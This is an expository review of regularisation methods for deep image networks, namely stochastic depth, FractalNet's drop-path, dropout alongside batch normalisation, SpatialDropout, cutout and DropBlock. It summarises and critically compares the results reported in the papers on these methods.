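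In *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) trained residual networks while skipping randomly chosen blocks. For each batch, the method sets a number b for each block to 0 with probability equal to the drop rate, and to 1 otherwise. The block outputs x + b × F(x), where x is its input and F(x) is the output of its layers. If b is 0, the next block receives x unchanged, and the batch does not update the skipped block's weights.

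The drop rate rises in a straight line from the first block to the last. In a network of L blocks, block number l has a drop rate of

(l/L) × the drop rate of the last block.

Huang and colleagues reasoned that early blocks should be present more reliably because all the later ones use their features. Their standard network had 110 layers in 54 blocks, and the last block had a drop rate of 0.5. The first block then has a drop rate of about 0.01 and the 27th a rate of 0.25. The expected number of skipped blocks is

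(1 + 2 + … + 54)/108 = 1,485/108 = 13.75,

which leaves about 40 of the 54 blocks in an average training step. The number varies little, with a standard deviation of about 3. All 54 blocks are present only about once in 22 million steps, and training took about 176,000, so the full network almost certainly never trained as a whole.

At test time, the network keeps every block and multiplies each block's residual output, F(x), by that block's keep probability. If the input x is 5, F(x) is 2 and the keep probability is 0.5, the block passes on 7 when kept and 5 when dropped during training, and 6 at test time.

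Skipping blocks also saves computation. Training on CIFAR-10 took 15 hours and 7 minutes instead of 20 hours and 42 minutes. *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth* (2021) describes this as an advantage over dropout, which makes a network thinner but not shorter.

These are the test errors from the 2016 paper, except that the ImageNet figures are validation errors. Augmentation here means random shifts and mirror images of the training pictures:

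| Dataset | All blocks in training | Stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 13.63% | 11.66% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 6.41% | 5.25% |
| CIFAR-100, no augmentation | 44.74% | 37.80% |
| CIFAR-100, augmented | 27.22% | 24.98% |
| SVHN | 1.80% | 1.75% |
| ImageNet | 21.78% | 21.98% |

(The paper's own table gives 27.76% instead of 27.22% for augmented CIFAR-100, but the text and later citations use the lower figure.)

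### Easier optimisation or less overfitting

Huang and colleagues claimed that stochastic depth makes optimisation easier and regularises the network. In a deep network, the slope for an early weight is the product of many factors, at least one for each later layer, and it can shrink almost to nothing. A network that is shorter during training has fewer factors to multiply. They attributed the regularisation to the final network acting as an average of many networks of different depths.

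As evidence that stochastic depth makes optimisation easier, "Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth" reports larger gradients in an early convolutional layer throughout training, especially after each cut in the learning rate. But gradients also shrink when a network fits its training examples closely, because little error remains to correct, so any regulariser that prevents such a close fit could keep them large. Kaiming He and colleagues had also already trained a 1,202-layer network to almost zero training error without skipping any layers.

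The evidence that stochastic depth acts as a regulariser is better. Huang and colleagues trained a 1,202-layer network on CIFAR-10 and got a test error of 6.67% when they kept all blocks during training and 4.91% with stochastic depth. The 1,202-layer network outperformed the 110-layer one only when trained with stochastic depth, and was slightly worse otherwise. On CIFAR-100, stochastic depth lowered the error by 6.9 percentage points without data augmentation and by 2.2 with it, as one would expect if augmentation had already removed some of the overfitting.

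The ImageNet result is the hardest to explain if stochastic depth works by making optimisation easier. The network had 152 layers, so easier optimisation should have helped, but the error was slightly higher with stochastic depth after both 90 and 120 epochs. ImageNet has more than 20 times as many training images as CIFAR, which leaves less overfitting to prevent. Huang and colleagues suggested that larger networks might still benefit on ImageNet.

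Stochastic depth was not very sensitive to its one setting, the drop rate of the final block. On CIFAR-10, rates between 0.2 and 0.6 all gave competitive results, and a rate of 0.8 matched the ordinary network while cutting training time by 40%. Raising the rate with depth was consistently better than using the same rate for every block. Shallower networks needed lower rates.

Ordinary dropout, by contrast, gave practically no improvement in the 110-layer network at any dropout rate the group tried. They noted earlier reports that dropout loses its effect when combined with batch normalisation, which these networks used.

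### Deleting layers from trained networks

Stochastic depth might also make blocks less dependent on one another, since each has to work while others are missing. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, found that blocks in ordinary residual networks already depend little on one another. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 without stochastic depth and then removed one of its 54 blocks at a time, keeping the residual connection. Accuracy barely changed, except that it dropped modestly when they removed a block that reduces the image resolution. In a plain 15-layer network, removing any one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

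Veit and colleagues explained this by treating a residual network as a collection of paths. The signal can go through or around each block, so three blocks give 8 paths and 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴. A plain network has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it. Deleting a block from a residual network destroys half of its paths, and short paths are the most likely to survive. By the paper's formula, about 10% of the paths that go through ten blocks survive ten deletions, but only 0.04% of those that go through 27, the most common length.

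Veit and colleagues also measured the size of the gradients passed back through paths of different lengths. Almost all of the total came from short paths, 5 to 17 blocks long, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. When they trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks per batch, so that training used mainly these short paths, its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% for ordinary training.

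Removing many blocks did more damage. Removing 10 raised the error to around 20%, more than three times that of the intact network, though Veit and colleagues described the drop in performance as slight. Removing 20 caused performance to collapse. Because the error rose smoothly as more blocks were removed, they compared the network to an ensemble, a group of predictors whose outputs are combined.

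Larsson and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. If each block changes the signal only a little, removing one is like adding a little noise, which the remaining blocks may tolerate. Kaiming He and colleagues had found that individual layers do change the signal less in deeper residual networks. Both explanations predict that performance declines gradually as blocks are removed, so the deletion experiment can't be used to choose between them.

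Veit and colleagues repeated the single-block deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth and found it only slightly more robust than an ordinary one, mainly at the blocks that reduce resolution. Reducing co-adaptation between blocks is therefore unlikely to be the main reason stochastic depth succeeds on CIFAR-10, because ordinary networks already depend little on single blocks. It could still have reduced dependence on groups of blocks. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) reports that networks trained this way become resilient to skipped layers, and uses this to save computation after deployment. The two findings are compatible, since ordinary networks survive one deletion so well that stochastic depth can improve robustness much only when more blocks are skipped.

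### FractalNet and drop-path

Larsson and colleagues wanted to show that very deep networks can do without residual connections. They built FractalNet by repeating one expansion rule, which starts from a single convolutional layer:

1. Put two copies of the current network in sequence, each with its own weights.
2. Put a new convolutional layer beside them, with the same input.
3. Average the two outputs at a join.

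The first expansion gives a two-layer path beside a one-layer path. The second gives three columns, with one, two and four layers, and each further expansion doubles the length of the longest path. The main experiments stacked five of these three-column blocks, so the columns had 5, 10 and 20 layers across the whole network.

When a join averages its inputs, errors in one path can cancel errors in another. Suppose the join should output 10. If one path supplies 13 as an anchor and the other supplies 7 as a correction, the average is right although both paths are wrong. The pair will fail on new data if the correction relied on a coincidence in the training set. Drop-path removes one of the inputs at random, and the join averages whatever is left. In this example, the join then outputs 13 or 7, so training pushes each path towards 10 on its own.

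Larsson and colleagues used two ways of choosing what to drop, each for half of the training. In local sampling, each join drops each of its inputs with a probability of 15% but always keeps at least one. In global sampling, only one column stays active through the whole network, so no path can correct another. The active network therefore varied much more in depth than under stochastic depth, where the number of active blocks stays close to its average.

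These are the test errors for the 20-layer network:

| Dataset | Neither method | Drop-path and dropout | Deepest column alone, after training with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no augmentation | 35.34% | 28.20% | 29.05% |
| CIFAR-100, augmented | 23.30% | 23.73% | 24.32% |
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 10.18% | 7.33% | 7.27% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 5.22% | 4.60% | 4.68% |
| SVHN | 2.01% | 1.87% | 1.89% |

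The gains are large without augmentation. With augmentation, they are smaller on CIFAR-10, and the error on CIFAR-100 rises slightly. The paper's text attributes the fall in CIFAR-100 error from 35.34% to 28.20% to drop-path alone, but its table shows that the network also used dropout, at rates rising from 0 in the first block to 0.4 in the last. Srivastava and colleagues had lowered the error on CIFAR-100 by more than 6 points with dropout alone, in a different convolutional network. Without a run that used only drop-path, its contribution is unknown.

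Stochastic depth lowered a residual network's error on the same data by about as much, from 44.74% to 37.80%. (Larsson and colleagues give the first figure as 44.76%.) FractalNet had the lower final error, but it also had the lower error without any regularisation, and it had 38.6 million weights against 1.7 million for a 110-layer residual network. The final errors are therefore weak evidence of which way of dropping is better.

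The last column of the table is closer to a direct test of co-adaptation. After training, the network's 20-layer column worked almost as well alone as with the other two, and slightly better on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, so it evidently did not rely on them for correction. The paper doesn't report how well a column from a network trained without drop-path performs alone, so this independence may not be due to drop-path. Larsson and colleagues also took the result as a counterexample to the idea that very deep networks succeed by acting as ensembles, since a single column is only one path.

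Fractal training also made optimisation easier, especially for the deepest column. In smaller networks on CIFAR-100, a plain 40-layer network trained alone had a training loss of 0.580 and a test error of 38.84%. The same 40 layers, trained as a column of a fractal network with drop-path and then extracted, had a training loss of 0.016 and a test error of 31.75%. Columns of 5, 10 and 20 layers also had somewhat lower training losses than plain networks of the same depth, but their test errors were no lower. Larsson and colleagues suggest that the shorter columns act as teachers. When drop-path removes a short column from a join, the deep column must replace its signal, and two of the deep column's layers need only approximate one layer in the neighbouring column.

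### Raising the drop rate during training

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues applied drop-path to NASNet, an image classifier partly designed by another neural network. That network proposed small arrangements of operations, called cells, and the researchers trained 20,000 candidates on CIFAR-10 to find good ones. NASNet stacks many copies of the best cell. Each copy contains several parallel paths, which drop-path can remove separately.

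Dropping paths at a fixed rate did not help much. Zoph and colleagues found that raising the rate linearly during training improved results significantly on both CIFAR and ImageNet, and they named this method ScheduledDropPath. Ordinary dropout on the convolutional filters made the network worse. Their paper gives no figures for these comparisons, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The 2.40% error it reports on CIFAR-10 also depends on the new architecture and on cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. The schedule resembles the one Mignacco and Mori later derived for dropout in their small model, where removing units early wasted useful updates.

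### Co-adaptation in architecture search

Training 20,000 candidate networks takes a lot of computation. Bender, Kindermans and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Simplifying One-Shot Architecture Search*, instead trained one large network that contained every candidate. At each position, it ran several operations side by side, such as convolutions of different sizes, and added up their outputs. To score a candidate, they switched off all the operations it did not use and measured the accuracy of the remaining network. They then retrained the best candidates from scratch.

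Co-adaptation is a practical problem here even if the large network does not overfit. If the operations have learned to rely on one another, switching off even an unimportant one can ruin the predictions, and the score says little about how good the candidate would be after separate training. Bender and colleagues therefore dropped random operations during training, which they called path dropout. An operation with k incoming paths drops each of them with probability

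r^(1/k),

so the chance of losing all k is always r. With r = 0.05, the drop rate is 0.22 for two paths and 0.65 for seven.

The scores depended heavily on r. With r at one in a million, the network kept more than 85% of its paths at each step and performed badly when it lost many at once. Most candidates scored very low, and the best ones did not always score highest. With r = 0.3, scores fell in a narrow range between 66% and 78%, because the network no longer relied mainly on its most useful operations. For the main search, the group started without path dropout and increased it steadily until r reached 0.1. With this schedule, the scores ranked a sample of candidates in nearly the same order as separate training did.

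Some dependence was useful for this purpose. Candidates trained separately had accuracies of 92.0% to 94.5%, but their scores in the shared network ranged from about 30% to 90%. Bender and colleagues attribute this wider range to the shared network coming to rely on its most useful operations, so that candidates lacking them do very badly. Path dropout has to preserve this reliance while removing the reliance on unimportant operations.

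Later methods changed how operations are dropped. *Single Path One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Uniform Sampling* (2019) trains only one randomly chosen path at a time, much like global drop-path, so it has no drop rate to tune. *DropNAS* (2022) drops operations in groups and presents evidence that co-adaptation also harms DARTS, a method that searches for architectures by gradient descent.

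### How DropPath came to mean stochastic depth

In much current software, a layer called DropPath performs stochastic depth, not the method from FractalNet. The name spread from timm, a widely used library of image models by Ross Wightman (2020). Wightman first called the layer DropConnect in his version of EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers. In a code comment, he identifies the method as stochastic depth and explains that he changed the name to "drop path" because "DropConnect" was misleading, as it already referred to a different form of dropout. The library's change log, *Archived Changes*, lists the new name in an entry from around February 2020.

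Other projects copied the code along with its name. Towhee reproduces Wightman's comment in full, and NVIDIA's *Regularization* page describes its DropPath as "Cut & paste from timm master". PyTorch's *stochastic_depth* function keeps the original name. Stochastic depth can remove only the path through the block, while FractalNet's drop-path can remove any input to a join as long as one remains. The confusion is understandable because a residual connection is also a join between two paths.

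The software versions also differ from the 2016 algorithm. Huang and colleagues skipped a block for a whole batch, whereas timm's layer decides separately for each example. MosaicML's *Stochastic Depth (Sample-Wise)* page offers both versions and traces the per-example one to Google's EfficientNet code. The timm layer drops a block's output after the network has computed it, so it does not save the 25% of training time that skipping blocks does. A later copy of the code, *drop path*, by default divides the surviving outputs by the keep probability during training, as in inverted dropout. With x = 5, F(x) = 2 and a drop rate of 0.5, this gives 9 or 5 in training and 7 at test time. The original method gives 7 or 5 in training and 6 at test time.

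## Convolutional networks and DropBlock, 2015 to 2020

In 2014, Srivastava and colleagues lowered error substantially by adding dropout to convolutional layers, but most designers of later image classifiers left it out. One reason was batch normalisation, which seemed to serve the same purpose and often worked poorly in combination with dropout. The other was that neighbouring activations in a convolutional layer carry much the same information, so dropping single units removes little of what the rest of the network receives. DropBlock, which three Google researchers introduced in 2018, drops whole square regions instead.

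### Batch normalisation as a substitute for dropout

Batch normalisation keeps activations on a stable scale during training. For each unit, it subtracts the mean over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map, or channel. All positions in a map share the same mean and standard deviation. At test time, the network uses averages stored during training, so its output for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

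Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced batch normalisation mainly to speed up training, but they found that it also acts as a regulariser. An image's normalised activations depend on the other images in its batch. For example, if a unit has the values 1 and 3 in a batch of two, the 3 becomes 1 after normalisation. If the values are 3 and 7, the 3 becomes −1. Real batches are larger, so the changes are much smaller, but each image still produces slightly different activations each time it appears in training. Ioffe and Szegedy reported that with this noise they could remove or weaken dropout.

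Their experiments don't test that claim in isolation. On ImageNet, the Inception classifier reached a validation accuracy of 72.2% after 31 million training steps. With batch normalisation as the only addition, it reached the same accuracy in 13.3 million steps and peaked at 72.7%. The best single network reached 74.8% without dropout, but it also had a learning rate 30 times higher, weight decay five times weaker, better shuffling of the training images and milder colour distortions. Any of these changes could have compensated for removing dropout. Ioffe and Szegedy used dropout again in some of the six networks in their final ensemble, at drop rates of 5% or 10% instead of the original 40%.

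### Why the two methods clash

Combining dropout with batch normalization often made networks worse. In *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* (2018), Li, Chen and colleagues traced this to the switch from training to testing. Inverted dropout keeps an activation's mean the same in both modes, but not its variance.

Suppose an activation x has mean c and variance v, and let p be the keep probability. During training, dropout turns x into x/p with probability p and into 0 otherwise. The mean is still c. The mean square is p × (c² + v)/p², or (c² + v)/p, and subtracting the squared mean gives

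training variance = (c² + v)/p − c².

At test time, dropout is off and the variance is v, but a batch normalisation layer directly after dropout still normalises with the variance it stored during training. If c is 0 and p is 0.5, the stored variance is 2v, so the normalised activations have a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1.

A nonzero mean makes the mismatch worse. If a ReLU receives inputs from a standard normal distribution, its output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. At a drop rate of 0.5, the stored variance is about 2.5 times the true variance. In a deep network, each layer also passes its wrongly scaled output to the next, so the errors can build up.

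The mismatch is smaller if a convolution comes between dropout and normalisation. The convolution adds up many inputs, so the independent dropout noise partly averages out, while any signal that the inputs share adds up. If all inputs have the same mean, variance and correlation ρ with one another, the ratio of test variance to training variance is

(v + S) / ((c² + v)/p − c² + S), where S = vρ(W − 1).

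Here W is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. As S grows, the ratio approaches 1. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, Xiang Li and colleagues found an average W of 2.9 for a thin residual network and 52.7 for a wide one. With c = 0, p = 0.5 and an assumed correlation ρ of 0.1, the ratio is 0.54 for the thin network and 0.86 for the wide one. Width helps only if the inputs are positively correlated, since S is zero when ρ is zero.

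### How much harm the mismatch explains

To test the explanation, the group trained four kinds of networks with a drop rate of 0.5, kept the weights fixed, and measured the means and variances again by running the training images through the network in test mode. If the mismatch were the only problem, the corrected networks should do at least as well as those trained without dropout. These are the error rates on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs:

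| Network | No dropout | Dropout just before normalisation | Same, corrected | Dropout before a convolution | Same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin ResNet, 110 layers | 23.73% | 32.45% | 26.57% | 25.50% | 25.20% |
| DenseNet | 22.58% | 31.45% | 26.98% | 25.00% | 23.92% |
| ResNeXt | 17.78% | 19.04% | 18.24% | 19.33% | 19.09% |
| Wide ResNet | 19.17% | 21.08% | 20.70% | 19.48% | 19.15% |

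The correction helped in every case, so the mismatch is harmful, but correcting it usually recovered only part of the loss. It recovered about half the loss for DenseNet with dropout just before normalisation, and 0.3 of 1.8 percentage points for the thin ResNet with dropout before a convolution. Only the wide network with dropout before a convolution returned to the error it had without dropout, and on CIFAR-10 it did slightly better (3.71% against 3.97%).

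Something besides the variance must therefore have gone wrong. A drop rate of 0.5 may be too high for the thin ResNet and DenseNet, which have fewer than 2 million weights each and could easily underfit. Underfitting is a less likely explanation for ResNeXt, which has about 34 million weights and also did not fully recover.

Li's group proposed two remedies. The simpler one places a single dropout layer between the last batch normalisation and the final classification. At a drop rate of 0.2, this lowered the ImageNet error of three large networks by about 0.2 percentage points each, for example from 21.70% to 21.48% for a 200-layer ResNet. On CIFAR, the effects were mostly small, and error fell in some cases and rose in others.

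The other remedy, Uout, multiplies each activation by a random number between 1 − β and 1 + β. For activations with a mean of zero, Uout with β = 0.1 changes the variance by about 0.3%, whereas dropout at a rate of 0.1 changes it by about 10%. Uout changes the variance less only because it adds less noise. Even at the maximum β of 1, its noise has the same variance as dropout noise at a rate of 0.25. Uout lowered the error by at most about 0.3 points.

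### Dropout in wide residual networks

Two years earlier, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, had found that dropout could still help in networks with batch normalisation. They built residual networks with fewer layers and many more channels, and put dropout between the two convolutions of each block. The drop rate was 0.3 on CIFAR and 0.4 on SVHN. Each cell gives the test error without and then with dropout:

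| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers, 10 times normal width | 4.00%, 3.89% | 19.25%, 18.85% | not reported |
| 16 layers, 4 times normal width | 5.02%, 5.24% | 24.03%, 23.91% | 1.85%, 1.64% |
| 52 layers, normal width | 6.43%, 6.28% | 29.89%, 29.78% | 2.08%, 1.70% |

The variance argument predicts that dropout will cause the most trouble in the thinnest network, but that network had the largest gain on SVHN. Zagoruyko and Komodakis point out that they used no data augmentation there, and that without dropout the training loss fell to very low values. Dropout therefore had more overfitting to prevent. On CIFAR, where they did augment the images, most of the gains were too small to be of much practical use. Whether dropout helps alongside batch normalisation evidently depends on how much the network overfits as well as on its width.

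### Correlated neighbours and SpatialDropout

The second problem with dropout in convolutional layers, unrelated to batch normalisation, is that ordinary dropout can slow training without preventing overfitting. Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014) reported this in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks*, after training a network to find joints such as wrists and elbows in film stills.

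Their explanation is that nearby parts of a photograph look alike, so neighbouring activations in a feature map are nearly equal, and so are their error gradients. If dropout removes one activation, its neighbour still passes nearly the same value forward and nearly the same gradient back to the shared filter. The filter gets a smaller update, as it would with a lower learning rate, but it learns the same thing. If nine neighbouring activations carry the same information, a drop rate of 0.5 removes all nine together once in 512 steps on average.

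Tompson and colleagues therefore used one random draw per feature map to keep or drop the whole map, a method they called SpatialDropout. For 256 maps of 14 × 14 activations, this takes 256 random draws instead of 50,176. SpatialDropout improved their results, especially on a dataset with only 3,987 training images. For wrists, it mainly reduced the number of predictions that were far from the true position.

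SpatialDropout, which drops whole feature maps, was not reliable in networks with batch normalisation. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, report that Park and Kwak found it did worse than ordinary dropout in such networks.

### Removing part of the image

DeVries and Taylor removed part of the input rather than parts of the feature maps. Their method, cutout, blanks out a square at a random position in each training image, so that region is missing from every feature map. When each map has its own mask, a region missing from one map may still be visible in another.

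Cutout with squares of 16 × 16 pixels lowered the test error of an 18-layer ResNet on the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10 from 4.72% to 3.99%. It lowered the error of a wide ResNet that already used dropout, batch normalisation and augmentation from 3.87% to 3.08%. On CIFAR-100, where smaller squares worked best, the error fell by 0.5 points for the 18-layer ResNet and 0.4 points for the wide ResNet.

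An early version of cutout hid the parts of the image that had caused the strongest activations in the previous epoch. Hiding random squares worked just as well, so the method did not have to find the features the network relied on most. DeVries and Taylor considered cutout closer to data augmentation than to dropout, because it in effect gives the network new images.

### How DropBlock works

Ghiasi, Lin and Le (2018), in *DropBlock*, applied the idea of cutout to the feature maps inside the network. At each training step, the method does the following:

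1. In each feature map, take the positions where a square of the chosen size, centred on that position, would fit inside the map. Mark each of them as a centre with a small probability, the seed rate.
2. Set all activations in the square around each centre to zero. Squares may overlap.
3. Multiply the remaining activations by the total number of activations divided by the number that remain.

Each channel can have its own mask, or all channels can share one, though separate masks tended to work better. At test time, the network keeps all activations. The paper's pseudocode has zeros and ones mixed up in the first two steps. It marks centres with ones but expands the zeros, which would erase almost the entire map.

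Users choose a drop rate q and a block size b, and the seed rate follows from them. For a map of f × f activations, it is

seed rate = q/b² × f²/(f − b + 1)².

The first factor accounts for the b² activations that each centre removes, and the second accounts for centres lying only in the inner (f − b + 1)² positions.

On a 14 × 14 map with 7 × 7 blocks and a drop rate of 0.1, the seed rate is 0.1/49 × 196/64 = 0.00625. Each map has 64 possible block centres, of which 0.4 are selected on average. About two thirds of maps lose nothing, and the rest lose at least one block, which covers a quarter of the map. If a map loses one block, step 3 multiplies its surviving activations by 196/147, or 1.33.

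Because squares can overlap, the average drop rate is about 9.3% rather than the nominal 10%. The rate also varies with position. An activation in the middle of the map is within reach of 49 possible centres and is dropped about 26% of the time, while one in a corner is within reach of only one and is dropped 0.6% of the time.

On a 7 × 7 map with the same settings, the square fits in only one position, so the seed rate is 0.1 and DropBlock removes the whole map with that probability, as SpatialDropout does. With a block size of 1, DropBlock is ordinary dropout.

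A fixed drop rate did not work well because removing large regions early in training interfered with learning. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore increased the rate linearly from zero to its final value, much like ScheduledDropPath. This also made the results less sensitive to the choice of final rate.

### DropBlock's results on ImageNet

The main experiments used ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers. These are the accuracies on ImageNet's validation images, averaged over three runs for most methods:

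| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No addition | 76.51% |
| Cutout | 76.52% |
| Dropout, rate 0.3 | 76.80% |
| Stochastic depth (under the name DropPath), rate 0.1 | 77.10% |
| Label smoothing | 77.17% |
| SpatialDropout, rate 0.1 | 77.41% |
| AutoAugment | 77.63% |
| DropBlock, rate 0.1, block size 7 | 78.13% |
| DropBlock and label smoothing | 78.35% |

Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct answer a probability slightly below 1, and AutoAugment alters the training images according to a learned policy. DropBlock did better than either. It beat the plain network by 1.6 points, while results varied by less than 0.1 between runs.

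The comparison with the other dropping methods is less even, because Ghiasi and colleagues applied dropout and SpatialDropout only to the convolutions inside the residual blocks, but applied DropBlock to the residual connections as well. Their charts show that DropBlock's accuracy rose when they also applied it to the residual connections, and rose again with the gradual schedule. Some of its lead therefore comes from where and when it drops activations.

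DropBlock acted on the last two groups of layers, whose feature maps are 14 × 14 and 7 × 7. In the 7 × 7 group, it dropped whole maps, as SpatialDropout does. In the 14 × 14 group, Ghiasi and colleagues divided the seed rate by four, so only about one map in ten had a square dropped at any step. DropBlock's lead of 0.7 points over SpatialDropout must come from these few squares, the residual connections or the schedule.

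DropBlock also needed long training. Ghiasi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 270 epochs instead of the usual 90. Because the plain network started to overfit during that time, they reported the highest validation accuracy each network reached. This avoids penalising the plain network for the longer schedule, but it makes all the figures slightly optimistic, because the same images were used both to choose the best point in training and to measure accuracy there.

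The gain was much smaller for AmoebaNet-B, a stronger network found by evolutionary search. DropBlock raised its accuracy from 82.25% to 82.52%. The network already had a dropout layer just before its final classification.

### Detection and segmentation

Two further experiments allow a fairer test of the squares themselves, because they compare block sizes with everything else fixed. In the first, Ghiasi and colleagues trained RetinaNet, a network that finds and labels objects in photographs, from random starting weights. Average precision, the standard score for this task, rose as follows:

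| Setting | Average precision |
|---|---|
| No DropBlock | 36.8 |
| Block size 1 | 37.9 |
| Block size 3 | 38.3 |
| Block size 5 | 38.4 |
| Block size 7 | 38.2 |

Of the total gain of 1.6, single units account for 1.1. Dropping them in squares added at most 0.5.

The second experiment was on segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to an object or the background. The score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. It was 47.2 without DropBlock, 51.0 when dropping single units and 53.4 when dropping blocks of 16 × 16, at a drop rate of 0.8. Again, dropping single units was enough for more than half of the gain. Starting from weights already trained on ImageNet gave a score of 74.6, so DropBlock made up for only a small part of the missing data.

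Dropping single units can still work well in convolutional layers when the network overfits badly, so these results count against the view that ordinary dropout is almost useless there. Correlation between neighbouring units does weaken it, because the neighbours of a dropped unit carry much of the same information. Dropping square blocks of units helps.

### Less co-adaptation or harder training

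Ghiasi and colleagues argued that when a whole region is missing, a network has to use evidence from other regions. They supported this with class activation maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to a class's score. The plain network tended to concentrate on one or a few regions, while networks trained with DropBlock responded to several regions spread over the object.

A network can use more regions of an image without being less co-adapted. A network that recognises a dog from its head alone needs no other evidence. One that responds to the head, legs and tail might recognise the dog from any one of them or might need all three, and the activation maps look the same in both cases.

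Damaging the trained networks gives better evidence. Ghiasi and colleagues applied DropBlock at test time and found that accuracy fell as the drop rate rose. In the plain network, it fell faster with 7 × 7 blocks than with single units. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the conclusion drawn from it and the rest of the passage require this version.) A network trained with single-unit dropping withstood the loss of single units but not of blocks, while one trained with block dropping withstood both, so the evidence it used was at least partly redundant across regions.

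But each network was robust to the kind of damage used in its training, which any successful training method would achieve. The tests don't show that this robustness caused the better accuracy on intact images. AutoAugment and label smoothing remove no units, yet their gains on ImageNet were about 70% and 40% as large as DropBlock's. The long training and gradual schedule also suggest that DropBlock works much like data augmentation, by making the training task harder to memorise.

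### The penalty for dropping blocks

Pal, Lane and colleagues (2019), in *On the Regularization Properties of Structured Dropout*, calculated what dropping units in blocks does to the training error. They studied a linear network with one hidden layer, divided its units into fixed blocks that don't overlap, and dropped each block as a whole with probability q. Over the training examples, this adds a penalty of

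q/(1 − q) × the sum, over blocks, of the squared size of the block's contribution to the output.

With one unit per block, it is the penalty that Cavazza's group had found for ordinary dropout.

The formula raises a problem for the co-adaptation explanation. If both units of the two-unit example are in one block and the drop rate is 0.5, the penalty applies to their combined output, a(s + n) + bn, and equals a² + (a + b)². At the co-adapted weights (1, −1), the penalty is 1, compared with 3 for ordinary dropout. The best weights under block dropping are (1/2, −1/2), so unit 2 still cancels all of unit 1's noise. The error on new data is 0.75, which is lower than the 2 of the original co-adapted pair but higher than the 0.61 with ordinary dropout.

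Dropping units in blocks can discourage dependence between blocks, but it doesn't discourage units that are always dropped together from depending on each other. Within a block, it only shrinks the combined output. When DropBlock uses a separate mask for each channel, a block consists of neighbouring outputs of the same filter, so dependence within it may do little harm. The dropped squares also change position at each training step, so an edge sometimes falls between neighbouring units and only one of them is dropped.

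At a fixed drop rate, this penalty shrinks as the layer gets wider, as the penalty for ordinary dropout does, because the network can divide the same computation among many identical blocks. Pal and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer can compute the same function with a penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

To keep the penalty from fading, they increased the drop rate with the number of blocks, just as Cavazza's group had increased it with the number of units. A keep probability of 0.5 for one block has to fall to about 0.06 for 16 blocks, so fewer than one block survives on average, which is far too few for ordinary training.

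With this adjusted rate, the best solutions are balanced, meaning every block contributes equally. The penalty becomes the squared k-support norm, which depends on the strengths of the patterns in the learned function. Suppose a function has two patterns, of strengths 3 and 1, and the base drop rate is 0.5. When single units are dropped, the penalty is the squared nuclear norm, (3 + 1)² = 16. A function with one pattern of strength √10 has the same sum of squares but a penalty of only 10, so dropout penalizes it less. When blocks of two units are dropped, both functions have a penalty of 10. Larger blocks therefore weaken dropout's bias toward simple, low-rank functions.

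Pal and colleagues suggest that the k-support norm may help to explain why DropBlock did better than dropout, since the norm had worked well on some other datasets. They tested their formulas by adding a layer of 80 units to ResNet-50, applying DropBlock to that layer, and training on small sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The loss came close to the predicted minimum. This supports the theory for dropping units in the last hidden layer, but Ghiasi and colleagues had used DropBlock in convolutional layers, where later non-linear functions change the effect. Pal and colleagues also show that, for squared error, DropConnect has the same average penalty as dropout, which fits Wan and colleagues' finding that neither method was consistently better.

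*Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets* (2026) suggests that block dropping keeps more of its effect in wide networks than unit dropping does. It compares ordinary dropout with the version that Chizat and colleagues tested, which affects only the updates. In residual networks trained on MNIST, the two became more alike as the networks grew. With independent masks, making the network four times wider or four times deeper roughly halved the difference. With one mask shared across the width of a layer, only more depth reduced it. Shared masks thus kept disturbing the predictions of wide layers, where independent noise would have averaged out.

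### Later comparisons

Later tests found smaller benefits from DropBlock than the original paper reported. In *R-Block*, Wang and Hu (2023) compared the methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. DropBlock raised accuracy by 0.04 to 0.11 percentage points in five comparisons, and SpatialDropout did about equally well. Ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.5 lowered accuracy in all four of its comparisons, by up to 0.8 points.

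Differences as small as DropBlock's could easily be due to chance. Wang and Hu were also presenting a rival method, and they used 3 × 3 squares and shorter training than the ImageNet experiments. Their results show that DropBlock doesn't always help, but they don't refute the gain on ImageNet. Their own method passes each image through the network twice with different regions missing and penalises disagreement between the two predictions. It gained 0.4 to 1.1 points, but the second pass adds computation.

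Pham and Le (2021), in *AutoDropout*, trained a controller to propose a dropout pattern for each channel and layer, and used the resulting validation performance to improve its proposals. Dos Santos and Papa (2022), in *Avoiding Overfitting*, surveyed recent regularisers for convolutional networks and found that about 44% changed the input images rather than the inside of the network.

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 still give mixed results for dropping methods in convolutional networks. In *Dynamic DropConnect*, these methods mostly raised accuracy in AlexNet and VGG, which predate batch normalisation, but ordinary dropout slightly lowered it in a small network on MNIST. In the 2026 benchmark by Opperman and colleagues, dropping whole channels severely hurt performance on CIFAR-10 in a network tuned without it.

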